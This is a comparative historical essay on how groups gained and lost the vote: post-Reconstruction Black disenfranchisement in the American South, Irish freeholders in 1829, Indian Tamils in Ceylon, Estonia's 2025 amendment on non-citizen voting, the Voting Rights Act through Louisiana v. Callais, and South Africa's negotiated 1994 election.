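The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904. Most of the fall came after an 1896 law made everyone register again under stricter rules, and before the state constitution of 1898 introduced a literacy test and a poll tax. The 1896 figure overstates Black political power, because landowners and election officials controlled or invented many votes in the plantation parishes.

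The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that the disenfranchisement laws merely confirmed what violence, fraud and intimidation had already achieved. The historian J. Morgan Kousser answered in 1974 that disenfranchisement would have failed without them. Using ecological inference, he found that Black turnout fell less in the years just before the laws than just after.

Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2012), in *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name*, tested both views with county voting returns from 1872 to 1912. They measured how the relationship between a county's turnout and the Black share of its population changed over time and after each law. In Mississippi in 1876, turnout was slightly higher in counties where a larger share of residents were Black. By 1888, two years before the new constitution, it was much lower in those counties. By 1892, the trend line predicted almost no votes in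 a county that was entirely Black.

Jones and colleagues conclude that informal methods caused most of the disenfranchisement of Black men, and that the laws made it total about ten to thirteen years sooner. They also find that lynchings, murders by mobs that claimed to be punishing crimes, reduced Black turnout.

Officials did not record turnout by race, so Jones and colleagues had to estimate it by ecological inference from county data. Their estimates could be wrong if white voters in heavily Black counties changed their behaviour. They reply that some counties were more than 65 percent Black, so white voters' behaviour would have had to change by an implausible amount to explain the fall in turnout. Fraud is a harder problem. They left out Texas because its recorded votes sometimes exceeded a county's whole population, but less obvious ballot-stuffing elsewhere could hide when Black men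 stopped voting.

Gray and Jenkins studied elections for president and governor in all fifty states from 1870 to 1970. They found that the poll tax was the main cause of disenfranchisement in the South and could keep nearly a quarter of the electorate from voting. This appears to contradict Jones and colleagues, but Gray and Jenkins set out to measure the effects of formal laws, so their result is better evidence of which law mattered most than of whether law mattered more than violence.

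The evidence suggests that violence and law both reduced Black voting, in proportions that varied by state. In Mississippi and South Carolina, Democrats had broken Black voting power before they rewrote their constitutions, and they could hardly have won control of those conventions otherwise. In North Carolina, Black voters helped to win a statewide election in the 1890s, so more of their voting power remained for the later laws to remove. Laws were also easier to sustain, because a mob had to return before every election, while a poll tax applied each year and did not attract federal troops.

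Many white men also lost the vote, and Democratic leaders had little objection because poor white farmers had supported their opponents too. Masur and Downs report that overall turnout in Mississippi fell from 70 percent of adult men in the 1870s to 15 percent in the early twentieth century. Between 1904 and 1948, turnout in presidential elections averaged under 26 percent across the South and 67 percent in the rest of the country. Most Black Southerners did not regain an effective vote until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

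## Votes taken back by law: Ireland, Ceylon and Estonia

Legislatures took the vote from a particular group in Ireland in 1829, in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) in 1948 and 1949, and in Estonia in 2025. They did so without a campaign of terror first, whereas white Southerners spent years attacking Black voters before taking the vote from most of them by law.

### Making voters in Ireland

Until 1801 Ireland had its own parliament, in which only Protestants could sit. In 1793 it gave Catholics the vote on the same terms as Protestants but kept the ban on Catholic members. According to Reid (2026), in *Reform, Religion, and Radicalism*, British governments pressed this and earlier concessions on an unwilling Irish parliament, often because they needed Catholic recruits in wartime. Britain had been at war with revolutionary France for about two months when the act became law.

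Most Catholics who gained the vote in the counties qualified as forty-shilling freeholders. Despite the name, few of them owned land. A tenant whose lease lasted for the lifetime of one or more named people counted as a freeholder, and could vote if the holding was worth at least forty shillings (£2) a year to him after rent. In County Cavan in 1826, 7,110 of the 7,814 registered voters were forty-shilling freeholders, according to *Registry of Freeholders in the County of Cavan*.

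A landlord chose which tenants got such leases, so he could create voters. Men voted in public, as they did in Britain before the secret ballot, and by custom a freeholder voted as his landlord wished. For the landlord, *d* was close to 100 percent, and every new lease increased *n*. In County Down, 23 forty-shilling freeholders registered in 1795, 8,199 in 1796 and 95 in 1797, according to the official return in DIPPAM's *Ireland*. Another 6,444 registered in 1801. A general election came about a year after each surge.

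Historians disagree about how far landlords deliberately multiplied these voters by dividing their land. According to the Cavan registry's introduction, landlords created the freeholds mainly, and perhaps only, for political power. Maguire, in *Subdivision and Subletting of Holdings*, agrees that some landowners did this but gives several other reasons why Irish farms became so small. The population was growing fast, crop prices were high before 1815, and anyone with a long lease could profit by dividing and subletting his land. Leases typically ran for half a century or more, during which the landlord could not easily stop his tenant from subdividing. History Weblog's *Emancipations Impact on Ireland* (2021) similarly describes some landlords as powerless, some as indifferent and some as wanting the votes.

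Much of the subdivision, then, was not planned by landlords. But a landlord could gain voters without dividing any land, by giving the right kind of lease to small tenants he already had. The surges in registration are therefore better evidence of deliberate vote-making than the small farms are, though they also need some caution. Jupp (1967), in *Irish Parliamentary Elections and the Influence of the Catholic Vote, 1801–20*, warns that Irish registers contained double, fictitious and renewed entries, so 8,199 registrations need not mean 8,199 new voters.

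For about thirty years the arrangement mostly worked as landlords hoped. In County Carlow the electorate tripled to about 2,000 after 1793, but the landed families kept dividing the seats by agreement. Grant (2025), in *Electoral Politics in County Carlow, 1761-1841*, finds no serious challenge to these families until 1830. Jupp thinks historians have overstated landlords' control across Ireland, and argues that Catholic voters were already influencing elections and some members' conduct in Parliament before 1820.

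### The freeholders' revolt

The Union of 1801 merged the Irish parliament into the British one, but Catholics still could not sit in Parliament. In 1823 the lawyer Daniel O'Connell founded the Catholic Association to campaign for Catholic emancipation, which by then chiefly meant the right to enter Parliament and hold high office. The next year he opened the Association to anyone who paid a penny a month. Collecting the pennies gave it a network of local committees, supported by parish priests.

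In the 1826 general election the Association turned this network against Lord George Beresford, whose family had held a County Waterford seat since the Union. Its candidate was Henry Villiers Stuart, a Protestant landowner who supported emancipation. The plan, devised mostly by a local leader named Thomas Wyse, was to ask Beresford's own tenants to vote against him. Broderick, in *The Waterford County Election of 1826*, reports that even O'Connell doubted it at first, because the national leaders regarded the freeholders as their landlords' political serfs.

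Stuart won by 1,357 votes to 527. Wyse had estimated Beresford's earlier lead at more than 600. If the whole change came from voters switching sides, about 715 men deserted Beresford, roughly a third of the county's 2,199 forty-shilling freeholders. This figure is rough, because Wyse was working for Stuart and had reason to make the victory look dramatic. Freeholders in Louth, Monaghan, Westmeath and Cavan also rebelled that year, with less preparation.

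Landlords punished them. By September the Association had heard that the Beresford estates had served 500 eviction notices, and Catholics in Waterford set up a fund for the victims. But evictions could not change the county's religious makeup. A count in 1834 found fewer than 9,000 Protestants among its 178,000 people.

Two years later the Association ran a Catholic. William Vesey Fitzgerald, a member for County Clare, had to stand for re-election because he had accepted a government post. He was popular with both Catholics and Protestants, and two local men declined out of friendship to oppose him, so O'Connell stood himself. The law barred Catholics from taking a seat but not from running for one. According to Barron's *The Clare Election of 1828*, O'Connell's two chief canvassers offered to fight a duel with any landlord who objected to their approaching his tenants. O'Connell won by 2,057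 votes to 982. History Home's *The County Clare Election, 1828* reports that a senior police officer warned the government that the division in Irish society was beginning to affect the police.

### The bargain of 1829

The Duke of Wellington's government had opposed emancipation but now faced the prospect of similar results across Ireland at the next general election. It gave way, and on 13 April 1829 two acts became law together. One let Catholics sit in Parliament, and the other took back votes by raising the qualification for voting in Irish counties from forty shillings to £10.

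Barr, in *The Irish Reform Act of 1868*, says the second act was designed to limit Catholic political power and estimates that the county electorate fell by more than four-fifths, from some 216,000 to perhaps 37,000. A speaker in the Commons debate of June 1832, recorded in Hansard, gave a proportionally larger fall, saying that there had really been about 200,000 voters before 1829 and that the act had left 25,000. He was arguing for a wider franchise, so he had reason to choose a low figure, but the old registers were certainly inflated.

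The government could defend the change as removing dependent voters. Beresford's supporters had accused priests of threatening Catholics with hell if they voted the wrong way, and landlords had clearly treated the same men as property. Yet Parliament had tolerated the landlords' control for decades and changed the law only when that control failed.

Most of the Catholics who lost the vote were not the ones who gained from emancipation. Emancipation let Catholics sit in Parliament, which a barrister could afford but a tenant with a few acres could not. O'Connell had accepted a similar exchange of votes for emancipation during negotiations in 1825. He objected to it in 1829, but Catholic leaders did not risk emancipation to save the poorer men's votes.

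The law also let landlords keep the electorate small by no longer granting the leases that still carried the vote. Barr cites the historian K. T. Hoppen's estimate that the electorate shrank between 1832 and 1850, though the population was growing for most of that time. In the Irish counties, one person in 116 could vote, compared with one in 24 in England and Wales. A recent election in County Meath had drawn only 250 voters when, in 1850, Parliament replaced the lease test with one based on the value of the land a man occupied. This added about 135,000 county voters. Poorer men had to wait until the Third Reform Act of 1884.

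### Ceylon's estate workers

From the nineteenth century, British planters brought Tamil workers from southern India to Ceylon's central highlands to pick coffee and later tea. These Indian Tamils, also called hill-country or plantation Tamils, were a separate community from the Ceylon Tamils, whose ancestors had lived in the north and east of the island for many centuries. By 1946 the Indian Tamils made up about 12 percent of the population.

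Ceylon adopted universal suffrage in 1931, while still a colony, though Indian Tamils had to pass extra residence tests. The number of registered voters of Indian origin rose from 100,000 to 145,000 by 1936, according to Tamil Nation's *Plantation Tamils*. Some politicians from the Sinhalese majority were already trying to reduce their numbers. In 1939 the State Council, the colonial legislature, considered a resolution to deport 15,000 Indians. The Ceylon Indian Congress, a party and later a trade union, formed the same year after the Indian leader Jawaharlal Nehru visited and urged Indians there to unite.

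In the 1947 election, Indian Tamils won seven of the 95 elected seats in Parliament by Tamil Nation's count, or six counting only members the Congress formally sponsored. Estate workers were close to a majority in several hill districts. Accounts of the election commonly say that Indian Tamil votes also helped left-wing candidates in as many as 20 other districts. The conservative United National Party (UNP) won only 42 seats, and its leader, D. S. Senanayake, needed independents and smaller parties to govern.

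Ceylon became independent in February 1948, and its parliament passed the Citizenship Act within the year. A person born on the island generally counted as a citizen only if his father had been born there too. A second law, in 1949, let Indian and Pakistani residents apply for citizenship if they had lived in Ceylon long enough and could prove it. Senanayake had sought such conditions in earlier talks with Nehru, including seven years' residence for married people, ten for unmarried people and proof of adequate means, but Nehru had refused them. A third law, also in 1949, restricted the vote to citizens.

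Daily FT's *A sad sorry tale of two lands* says both routes to citizenship required documents that most estate workers, being illiterate, did not have. Many Sinhalese villagers had no birth or marriage certificates either. Colombo Telegraph recalls an argument from the resulting court case that most of the country, including Senanayake, would have lost citizenship under a strict reading of the act. Officials nonetheless applied the strict reading to the estates. More than 800,000 people applied, and officials eventually accepted applications covering about 134,000. The usual estimate is that the laws left some 700,000 people without citizenship or a vote.

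The laws did not name a community, much as the Southern literacy tests did not name a race. Ceylon's constitution prohibited laws that restricted one community and not others, and an official who heard appeals about the electoral register ruled that these laws broke it. In 1951 the Supreme Court overruled him, holding that the laws did not discriminate against the Indian community (judgment reproduced in LawNet's *Mudanayake et al. Petitioners and Sivagnanasunderam et al. Respondents*, 2016). The Privy Council in London, then Ceylon's highest court of appeal, agreed, accepting that a new state could decide who its nationals were.

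### Why Ceylon did it, and how long it lasted

Writers on the period give several motives, which could all have played a part. The UNP wanted to weaken the left, whose parties had gained from estate votes. Sinhalese politicians from the hills feared losing their districts to people they considered foreigners, and many resented planters for bringing Indian labour onto land that villagers might have farmed. Others doubted the workers' loyalty to a new country next to a much larger India.

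The UNP benefited from taking the vote away from estate workers. In 1952 it won 54 seats, and the Ceylon Indian Congress won none. Sympathy probably accounts for some of the gain, since Senanayake had died shortly before the election and his son led the party. But the Sinhalese advantage lasted because Parliament still allocated seats partly by population, and it went on counting estate workers who could no longer vote. A Sinhalese voter in the hills therefore counted for more than a voter elsewhere, much as white Southerners kept seats in Congress for Black residents whom they had disenfranchised.

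The Citizenship Act would not have passed so easily if the other minorities had all opposed it. The bill passed its second reading by 58 votes to 35, with the left against it. Colombo Telegraph's *Cooked up Commitments to Hill-country Tamils* lists four Ceylon Tamil members who voted for it, two of them ministers, and six who voted against. G. G. Ponnambalam, leader of the main Ceylon Tamil party, did not vote and was negotiating to become a minister. According to Weerawardena's *The Minorities and the Citizenship Act*, Ceylon's minorities had campaigned for half the seats in Parliament between them, a total that included the Indians. The Ceylon Tamil members who supported the bill therefore weakened their own side. In 1949 S. J. V. Chelvanayakam, who had voted no, founded a new party to seek Tamil self-government.

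In 1964, Ceylon and India agreed to divide the estate workers between them. India was to take 525,000 people and Ceylon 300,000, with 150,000 left for later discussion. Many of those whom Ceylon sent to India had never lived there. Even some Indian Tamils who became citizens could not vote on equal terms, because a law reproduced by LawNet assigned them to a separate "Indian and Pakistani electoral district". In 2003, 55 years after the first act, Parliament passed a law to give citizenship to the remaining people of Indian origin.

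### Estonia's non-citizens

After Estonia regained independence from the Soviet Union in 1991, it automatically recognised the citizenship of people who had been citizens before the Soviet annexation of 1940, and of their descendants. Hundreds of thousands of people did not qualify, mostly Russian speakers who had moved there under Soviet rule or whose parents had. Some passed a language examination and became Estonian citizens, some took Russian citizenship, and others became stateless and travelled on grey "alien's" passports.

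Only citizens could vote for the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, but the constitution gave all permanent residents a vote in local elections. Non-citizens first voted in them in 1993. By 2025 the rule covered long-term residents of any nationality aged 16 or over.

No official count shows how they voted, but surveys have long found that Russian speakers, whatever their citizenship, overwhelmingly supported the Centre Party, which promised to protect Russian-language schools and welfare spending. Their support helped the party govern Tallinn, the capital, from 2005 to 2024. The party also had many Estonian-speaking voters, especially among older and poorer people.

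Non-citizens were a small part of the national vote. Estonia had about 83,500 Russian citizens in 2024, and roughly a third of them, or about 28,000 people, had ever voted in its local elections (International IDEA, 2024). Somewhat fewer than 600,000 people vote in a typical local election. Even if these Russian citizens had supported one party at a rate 50 points higher than everyone else, they would have raised its national share by *n*(*d* − *h*), which is less than 2.5 points. The effect could be much larger in Tallinn and the towns near the Russian border.

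### The amendment of March 2025

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made this local vote a security question. Sixty-one members of the Riigikogu proposed a constitutional amendment that kept the vote for stateless residents and for citizens of EU and NATO countries, so few people other than Russians and Belarusians would have lost it. The final version, passed on 26 March 2025, took the vote from all citizens of non-EU countries before that October's elections and from stateless residents after them. Babel's *Russians and Belarusians banned from voting in local elections in Estonia* reports that 93 of the 101 members voted for it and seven against, with 68 votes needed. A rival proposal from 26 members to end stateless residents' vote at once had already failed, according to ConstitutionNet's *Estonia amends constitution to revoke voting rights* (2025).

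Supporters argued that citizens of a hostile state should not help govern Estonian towns. EWR Online's *Riigikogu pass bill to limit voting rights for Russians in Estonia* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Kristen Michal called the result a victory for all and said that "citizens of the aggressor states" would no longer make local decisions. Others pointed to Russian influence operations. Estonian World's *Third-country nationals lose the right to vote in Estonian local elections* explains another concern, that local votes can affect the choice of president. If the Riigikogu cannot agree on a president, an electoral college that includes local councillors chooses one.

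The security argument explains the first draft better than the final law. The final law also took the vote from stateless residents, who are not citizens of any aggressor state, and from Canadians and Americans, who are citizens of allies. The amendment had become a general rule that only citizens may vote in local elections, with an exception for EU citizens that EU law requires. That principle is respectable, and most countries follow it for national elections, but it would have been just as valid in 1993.

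Opponents could reply that these residents pay local taxes, use local schools and buses, and in many cases were born in Estonia. Excluding them also shows people whose loyalty is uncertain that Estonia has already judged them. President Alar Karis signed the amendment but said the state should have studied its effects more thoroughly first, according to Baltic News' *President Karis approves removal of third-country nationals’ voting rights in Estonia* (2025).

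Kohtla-Järve, a largely Russian-speaking town in the north-east, asked the Supreme Court to strike down the amendment, arguing that it interfered with the town's right to govern itself. ERR News' *Top court* reports that the judges disagreed, though they warned against changing the rules shortly before an election. Stateless residents voted for the last time that October. The Centre Party still won the most seats in Tallinn, which suggests that it had enough support among Russian speakers with Estonian citizenship to withstand the loss of other Russian speakers' votes.

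### Size, outside control and citizenship

| Place | Vote gained | Vote lost | People affected | Vote restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1793 | 1829 | Roughly 180,000 county voters | Partly in 1850, more fully in 1884 |
| Ceylon | 1931 | 1948–49 | About 700,000 people, including children | In stages, until 2003 |
| Estonia | 1993 | 2025 | 80,000 to 90,000 Russian citizens, and tens of thousands of others | Not restored |

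Both large and small groups lost the vote. Irish forty-shilling freeholders were the great majority of county voters, while Estonia's non-citizens cast perhaps one local vote in twenty. All three groups were strong in particular places but weak in the legislature that decided their future. Irish counties elected fewer than a tenth of the members at Westminster, Indian Tamils held seven of 95 seats in Ceylon, and non-citizens in Estonia elected nobody to the Riigikogu. German women in the 1920s, by contrast, were a majority of the voters who chose the national parliament.

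In each country, opponents said that someone else controlled the voters. The claim had most substance in Ireland, where landlords had directed their tenants' votes and priests did campaign. But Waterford and Clare are poor evidence for it, because tenants who risked eviction to vote against their landlord were showing more independence than before, whatever their priest had told them. In Ceylon the suspicion rested mostly on the workers' origins and on a party with "Indian" in its name, though the workers had ordinary reasons to support a union and the left. Estonia did have a hostile neighbour that ran influence operations, but two-thirds of the people under suspicion had never voted locally, so Moscow does not seem to have mobilised them successfully.

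Insecure citizenship made the vote easier to remove and harder to recover. Nobody disputed that Irish tenants were the king's subjects, so Parliament could take away their vote only by raising the property qualification, which a later Parliament could lower again. In Ceylon the government removed citizenship first, which made the loss of the vote look like the ordinary exclusion of foreigners. Reversing it required Ceylon and India to agree on which country hundreds of thousands of people belonged to. Estonia's non-citizens had never had more than a local vote. Many can still apply for citizenship, but they must pass the language examination, and Russian citizens must also give up their Russian passports, which some need to visit relatives.

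## Bloc voting that lasted: the American South after 1965 and South Africa in 1994

Black Southerners after 1965 and Black South Africans from 1994 were about as united in their voting as any newly enfranchised group on record, and both have kept the vote. Black Southerners were a minority in every state and depended on the federal government to protect their access to the polls. Black South Africans made up about three-quarters of their country's population and could protect themselves once they had voted, but a white government that controlled the army and the police first had to agree to hold the election.

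### How the Voting Rights Act worked

In the early 1960s, literacy tests and the fear of losing a job or a home still kept almost all Black Mississippians from registering. Congress passed laws in 1957, 1960 and 1964 that let the attorney general sue local officials, but the cases were slow, and officials who lost could switch to an obstacle the court order did not mention. In March 1965 police attacked people marching for the vote in Selma, Alabama, and television stations across the country showed the film. President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act that August.

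The Act used a formula to identify the worst places, so nobody had to prove discrimination county by county. The formula applied to any state or county that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents were registered or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election. It covered Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Virginia and about forty counties of North Carolina, along with a few places outside the South.

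The Act suspended the tests there at once. Where registrars still turned Black applicants away, the attorney general could send federal examiners, who decided who was eligible and gave the local office a list of names it had to accept. Federal observers could watch the voting and the count.

Section 5 of the Act dealt with officials' habit of inventing new obstacles to voting. A covered state or county that wanted to change any election rule, from the location of a polling place to the boundary of a district, first had to convince the attorney general or a federal court in Washington that the change would not discriminate by race. Before this requirement, known as preclearance, Black voters had to sue while a rule was already keeping them from the polls.

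The United States Commission on Civil Rights estimated that 6.7 percent of voting-age Black Mississippians were registered before the Act and 59.8 percent in 1967. White registration also rose, from about 70 percent to more than 91 percent, so the Black share of the electorate grew less than it would have if only Black registration had risen. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), noted that almost as many Black people registered in six Southern states in the five years after the Act as in the century before it.

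Some of the new Black voters would have registered anyway, because civil rights groups were running registration drives across the region. To isolate the effect of the Voting Rights Act, the political scientist Adriane Fresh (2018) compared North Carolina counties covered by the act's formula with counties in the state that were not. She found that coverage raised Black registration by 14 to 19 percentage points.

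### What the bloc gained

The new voters were overwhelmingly Democratic. Black men in 1867 had voted almost entirely for the Republicans, the party that had supported their rights, and their descendants voted Democratic for much the same reason. In 1964 Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Civil Rights Act, which banned racial discrimination in jobs and public places, while his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, voted against it in the Senate. More than nine in ten Black voters nationally chose Johnson that November, and in most presidential elections since then at least eight in ten have chosen the Democrat.

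Black officeholders also returned. Political scientists have compared the two periods of federal enforcement using lists of Black officeholders in the South from 1866 to 1912 and from 1969 to 1993. For Reconstruction, their model predicts two or three Black officeholders in a half-Black county that had federal troops and none in one that didn't. Preclearance made a similar difference after 1965. In counties subject to it, the predicted number rose from about two where a quarter of residents were Black to eight where three-quarters were. In other counties, a larger Black population had no clear effect.

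The same researchers compared the two banks of the Mississippi River. The Delta counties of Mississippi and Arkansas had the same soil and the same history of plantation slavery, but the Act's formula covered only Mississippi. They estimate that, in counties with the same Black share of the population, Black members held about 25 percent of county board seats in Mississippi and 6 percent in Arkansas. Mississippi had also seen a much larger civil rights campaign in 1964, and organisers who stayed on may explain part of the gap. The evidence from the 1870s also has a weakness, because the army did not post its troops at random.

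Gaining the vote also brought heavily Black counties more state aid. In *Valuing the Vote* (2014), Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington examined the aid Southern states gave each county over twenty years. After 1965, aid shifted towards heavily Black counties more in states that had used literacy tests until then than in Southern states that had not, such as Texas and Arkansas. Turnout followed the same pattern, and aid rose roughly in proportion to it. National programmes of the 1960s are unlikely to explain the difference, because they reached both groups of states. Few state legislators were Black yet, so the politicians who redirected the money must have been mostly white.

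### White voters change party

The white South had been Democratic since Reconstruction. In 1964 the Republican Barry Goldwater lost by a landslide nationally but won five Deep South states, taking 87 percent of the vote in Mississippi, where hardly any Black people could vote. Over the next three decades most white Southern voters became Republicans, first in presidential elections and much later in local ones. Republicans did not win a majority of the region's U.S. House seats until 1994.

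Political scientists long disagreed about the cause. Byron Shafer and Richard Johnston argued in 2006 that the South grew richer and its new middle class voted Republican for economic reasons, as the middle class did elsewhere. Ilyana Kuziemko and Ebonya Washington tested this in *Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?* (2018). Since 1958, Gallup had asked people whether they would vote for a well-qualified Black candidate nominated by their own party. Kuziemko and Washington classed white respondents who said no as racially conservative, and compared their party identification with that of other white respondents before and after President John Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill in 1963.

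Racially conservative white Southerners left the Democrats soon after the proposal, while most other white Southerners did not. These departures account for all of the Democrats' losses among white Southerners relative to white voters elsewhere from 1958 to 1980, and about three-quarters of those losses from 1958 to 2000. Rising incomes explain almost none of them. A single survey question is a crude measure of racial attitudes, but crude measures usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so I see no reason to doubt the main result.

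The realignment began in 1963, two years before the Voting Rights Act, when the dispute was mostly over segregated schools, jobs and restaurants. That timing complicates any description of the realignment as a backlash against Black voting, because white voters were reacting to civil rights in general, including the vote.

Whatever the mix of motives, the effect was large. In a state where Black voters cast a fifth of the ballots and give 90 percent of them to the Democrats, the party needs 40 percent of everyone else's votes to win. If that share falls to 30 percent, the party gets 42 percent of the total vote. Black voters there can vote freely and in large numbers and still lose every statewide election. Unlike the violence of the 1870s, this backlash left them with the vote and with a party that could not win without them.

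### Votes that count for less

White officials in the South also weakened Black votes without stopping anyone from casting them, which lawyers call vote dilution. Suppose a state has five districts and 40 percent of its voters are Black. A party wins 95 percent of Black votes and 10 percent of white votes. If the legislature spreads Black voters evenly, the party gets 44 percent of the vote in every district and loses all five. If it makes two districts 70 percent Black, the party wins those two. If it packs Black voters into one wholly Black district, the party wins only that one.

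This tactic depends on white voters also voting as a bloc. If a quarter of white voters in this imaginary state supported the party, it would win all five evenly spread districts with 53 percent of the vote in each.

In 1966, a year after the Voting Rights Act, Mississippi's legislature let counties elect their governing boards by a countywide vote, so that a white majority could choose every member. It also made some elected posts appointed and split the heavily Black Delta among several congressional districts. The state then elected no Black member of Congress until 1986. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that changes such as countywide voting needed preclearance, or federal approval in advance, which stopped many later schemes.

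Preclearance covered only new rules in some places, while Section 2 of the Act covered old and new rules everywhere. The Supreme Court narrowed Section 2 in 1980, in a case from Mobile, Alabama. Black residents made up 35 percent of the city's population but had never elected a candidate of their choice to its three-member commission, because the whole city voted for every seat. The Court ruled that the residents had to prove that officials intended to discriminate. According to Kagan, private plaintiffs filed 60 vote dilution suits in the year before the ruling and 10 in the year after.

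Congress answered in 1982 by amending Section 2 to prohibit any rule that *results* in minority voters having less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice. A compromise added that no group had a right to seats in proportion to its numbers. Four years later the Court explained how to prove a violation. The minority had to be numerous and close together enough to form a majority in a reasonably shaped district. It also had to vote as a bloc, and the white majority had to vote as a bloc strongly enough to defeat the minority's candidates. A court then looked at the wider circumstances.

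As a result, legislatures drew many more majority-Black districts. For a century after the Civil War, Black members had represented fewer than ten House districts, and at times none. By 2026 they represented 63, around 14 percent of the House, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court paves the way for largest-ever drop in Black representation* (2026).

### From Shelby County to Callais

In 2006 Congress renewed preclearance for 25 years by large majorities in both houses, but kept a coverage formula based on registration and turnout in the 1960s and 1970s. The Supreme Court struck down the formula in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), ruling five to four that it no longer reflected current conditions. Without a formula, preclearance applied almost nowhere, and Congress has not agreed on a new one. Texas announced on the day of the ruling that it would enforce a voter identification law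 that preclearance had blocked.

Researchers disagree about how much the loss of preclearance reduced minority voting. Kevin Morris and Michael Miller found that the turnout gap between white and Black voters grew faster in places that lost preclearance than in similar places elsewhere. Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White found no significant fall in participation. New obstacles may have deterred some voters, while anger at those obstacles and campaigns to overcome them may have brought out others.

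The Court next made Section 2 much harder to use against rules about casting ballots, in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021). Kagan wrote five years later that no such suit had succeeded since. But in 2023 the Court upheld the use of Section 2 against district maps in an Alabama case, and a lower court gave the state a new district where Black voters had a realistic chance of choosing the winner. In 2024 they elected Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat.

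*Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, began in the same way. About a third of Louisiana's residents are Black, but the map its legislature drew in 2022 gave them a majority in only one of six congressional districts. A federal judge held that the map probably violated Section 2. The legislature then drew a second majority-Black district, which ran some 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. It chose that shape to protect senior Republican members of Congress, including the Speaker of the House. Another group of voters sued, arguing that the new district sorted people by race.

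The Court agreed with them by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion held that Section 2 applies only when evidence strongly suggests that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. People who challenge a map must now offer an alternative, drawn without using race, that serves the state's political aims just as well. They must also show that Black and white voters vote differently in ways that party loyalty does not explain.

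Alito argued that the South had changed, and that Black turnout had exceeded white turnout in two of the last five presidential elections. Because federal courts do not hear complaints about maps drawn for party advantage, he also feared that Democrats would present such complaints as claims about race. Kagan replied that the overlap of race and party had once helped prove that a minority was losing because of bloc voting, and that the Court's majority had made it a defence for the state.

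Alito has a point that the motives are hard to tell apart. In Louisiana a map that hurts Democrats will also hurt Black voters, whatever the legislature intended. But for the same reason, a legislature that did want to weaken Black voters could call its map partisan, and a court could rarely show otherwise. The realignment of white Southerners had made race and party overlap so closely that the overlap weakened the law against vote dilution sixty years later.

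### The first elections after the ruling

Louisiana's governor suspended the state's House primaries within days of the Supreme Court's ruling, although early voting was about to begin (CBS News, *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*). A month later the legislature removed one of the state's two majority-Black congressional districts (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). WNYC's *How predominantly Black areas in 6 states have been split up* describes legislatures dismantling largely Black districts in Florida, Alabama and Tennessee.

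The law professor Travis Crum says that Republicans did not make the expected gains in November in four of the six Southern states that redrew their maps, and he attributes this to very high Black turnout (WashU, 2026).

Figures won again in Alabama even though the legislature had cut the Black share of his district's voting-age population from 48.7 to 39.9 percent. He took 53.8 percent of the vote, Everett reports in *Not a single statewide Republican won in Alabama's 2nd Congressional District*. If Black voters cast 40 percent of the ballots and 95 percent of them chose Figures, he also needed 26 percent of everyone else. If high turnout lifted the Black share of the ballots to 45 percent, he needed only 20 percent. Turnout may have had that effect, since voters in Montgomery County, which decided the race, cast 38 percent more ballots than in 2022. But every Republican running statewide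 also lost in the counties wholly inside the district, so some white voters had probably shifted toward the Democrats too.

Black representation in the House will still fall, from 63 members to 60, counting non-voting delegates, according to Wang's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally*. The largest fall on record is four, after the 1876 election. Retirements and ordinary defeats account for part of the change. Crum warns that nobody can tell from one election whether turnout will stay so high, and most states will redraw their maps again after the 2030 census.

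### South Africa's negotiated election

South Africa's new voters could not become a permanent minority because they were most of the population. The National Party, which drew its support mainly from Afrikaners, the descendants of Dutch-speaking settlers, had governed since 1948 under apartheid, which classified every person as white, Black African, Indian or Coloured, the official term for people of mainly mixed ancestry. White people, about 13 percent of the population, elected the government. Some Black African and Coloured men in the Cape had once voted alongside them, but Parliament removed Black Africans from the shared voter roll there in 1936 and Coloured voters in 1956.

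By the late 1980s South Africa's government faced sanctions, a stagnant economy and revolt in the Black townships. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released its leader Nelson Mandela after 27 years in prison. Talks on a new constitution began the next year.

De Klerk first had to deal with the white voters who had elected him. In February 1992 the Conservative Party, which wanted to keep apartheid, won a by-election in a previously safe National Party seat and claimed that he no longer had a mandate. He responded in March with a referendum of white voters on whether to continue reform through negotiation. About 69 percent voted yes, on a turnout of 85 percent, so the Conservatives could no longer say that he was acting against the wishes of white South Africans.

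The 1992 referendum result is weaker evidence that white voters accepted majority rule. De Klerk was promising them a constitution that would share power and prevent domination by any one group, and some yes voters expected a lasting veto. They got much less in 1994, but by then de Klerk had his mandate and did not need to ask them again.

### What the white minority kept

In 1992 Joe Slovo, the Communist leader and one of the ANC's chief negotiators, proposed what he called sunset clauses, concessions that would expire after a fixed period. He argued that the ANC had not defeated the government in war, and that soldiers, police and civil servants who expected to lose everything could wreck a new government from the inside. The ANC accepted the idea after much argument, and the interim constitution of 1993 included several guarantees.

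- For up to five years the country would have a Government of National Unity. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a share of cabinet posts, and a party with 80 could name a deputy president.
- Civil servants, most senior ones being white, kept their jobs and pensions when the government changed.
- The state could take private property only for a public purpose and with compensation, which a court would set if the two sides could not agree.
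- Parliament could not write the final constitution freely. It needed a two-thirds majority, and a new Constitutional Court had to check the text against principles that the parties had settled before the election.

Proportional representation helped too. A party needed only about a quarter of one percent of the national vote to win a seat, so small white parties could expect to be in parliament.

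Some of the reassurance came from policy rather than the constitution. The ANC had spoken of nationalising mines and banks but dropped the idea. Mandela kept de Klerk's finance minister and central bank governor in office. White South Africans gave up control of the government but kept most of the farmland, the companies and the professional jobs. In the 2011 census, the average white household still earned about six times as much as the average Black African one.

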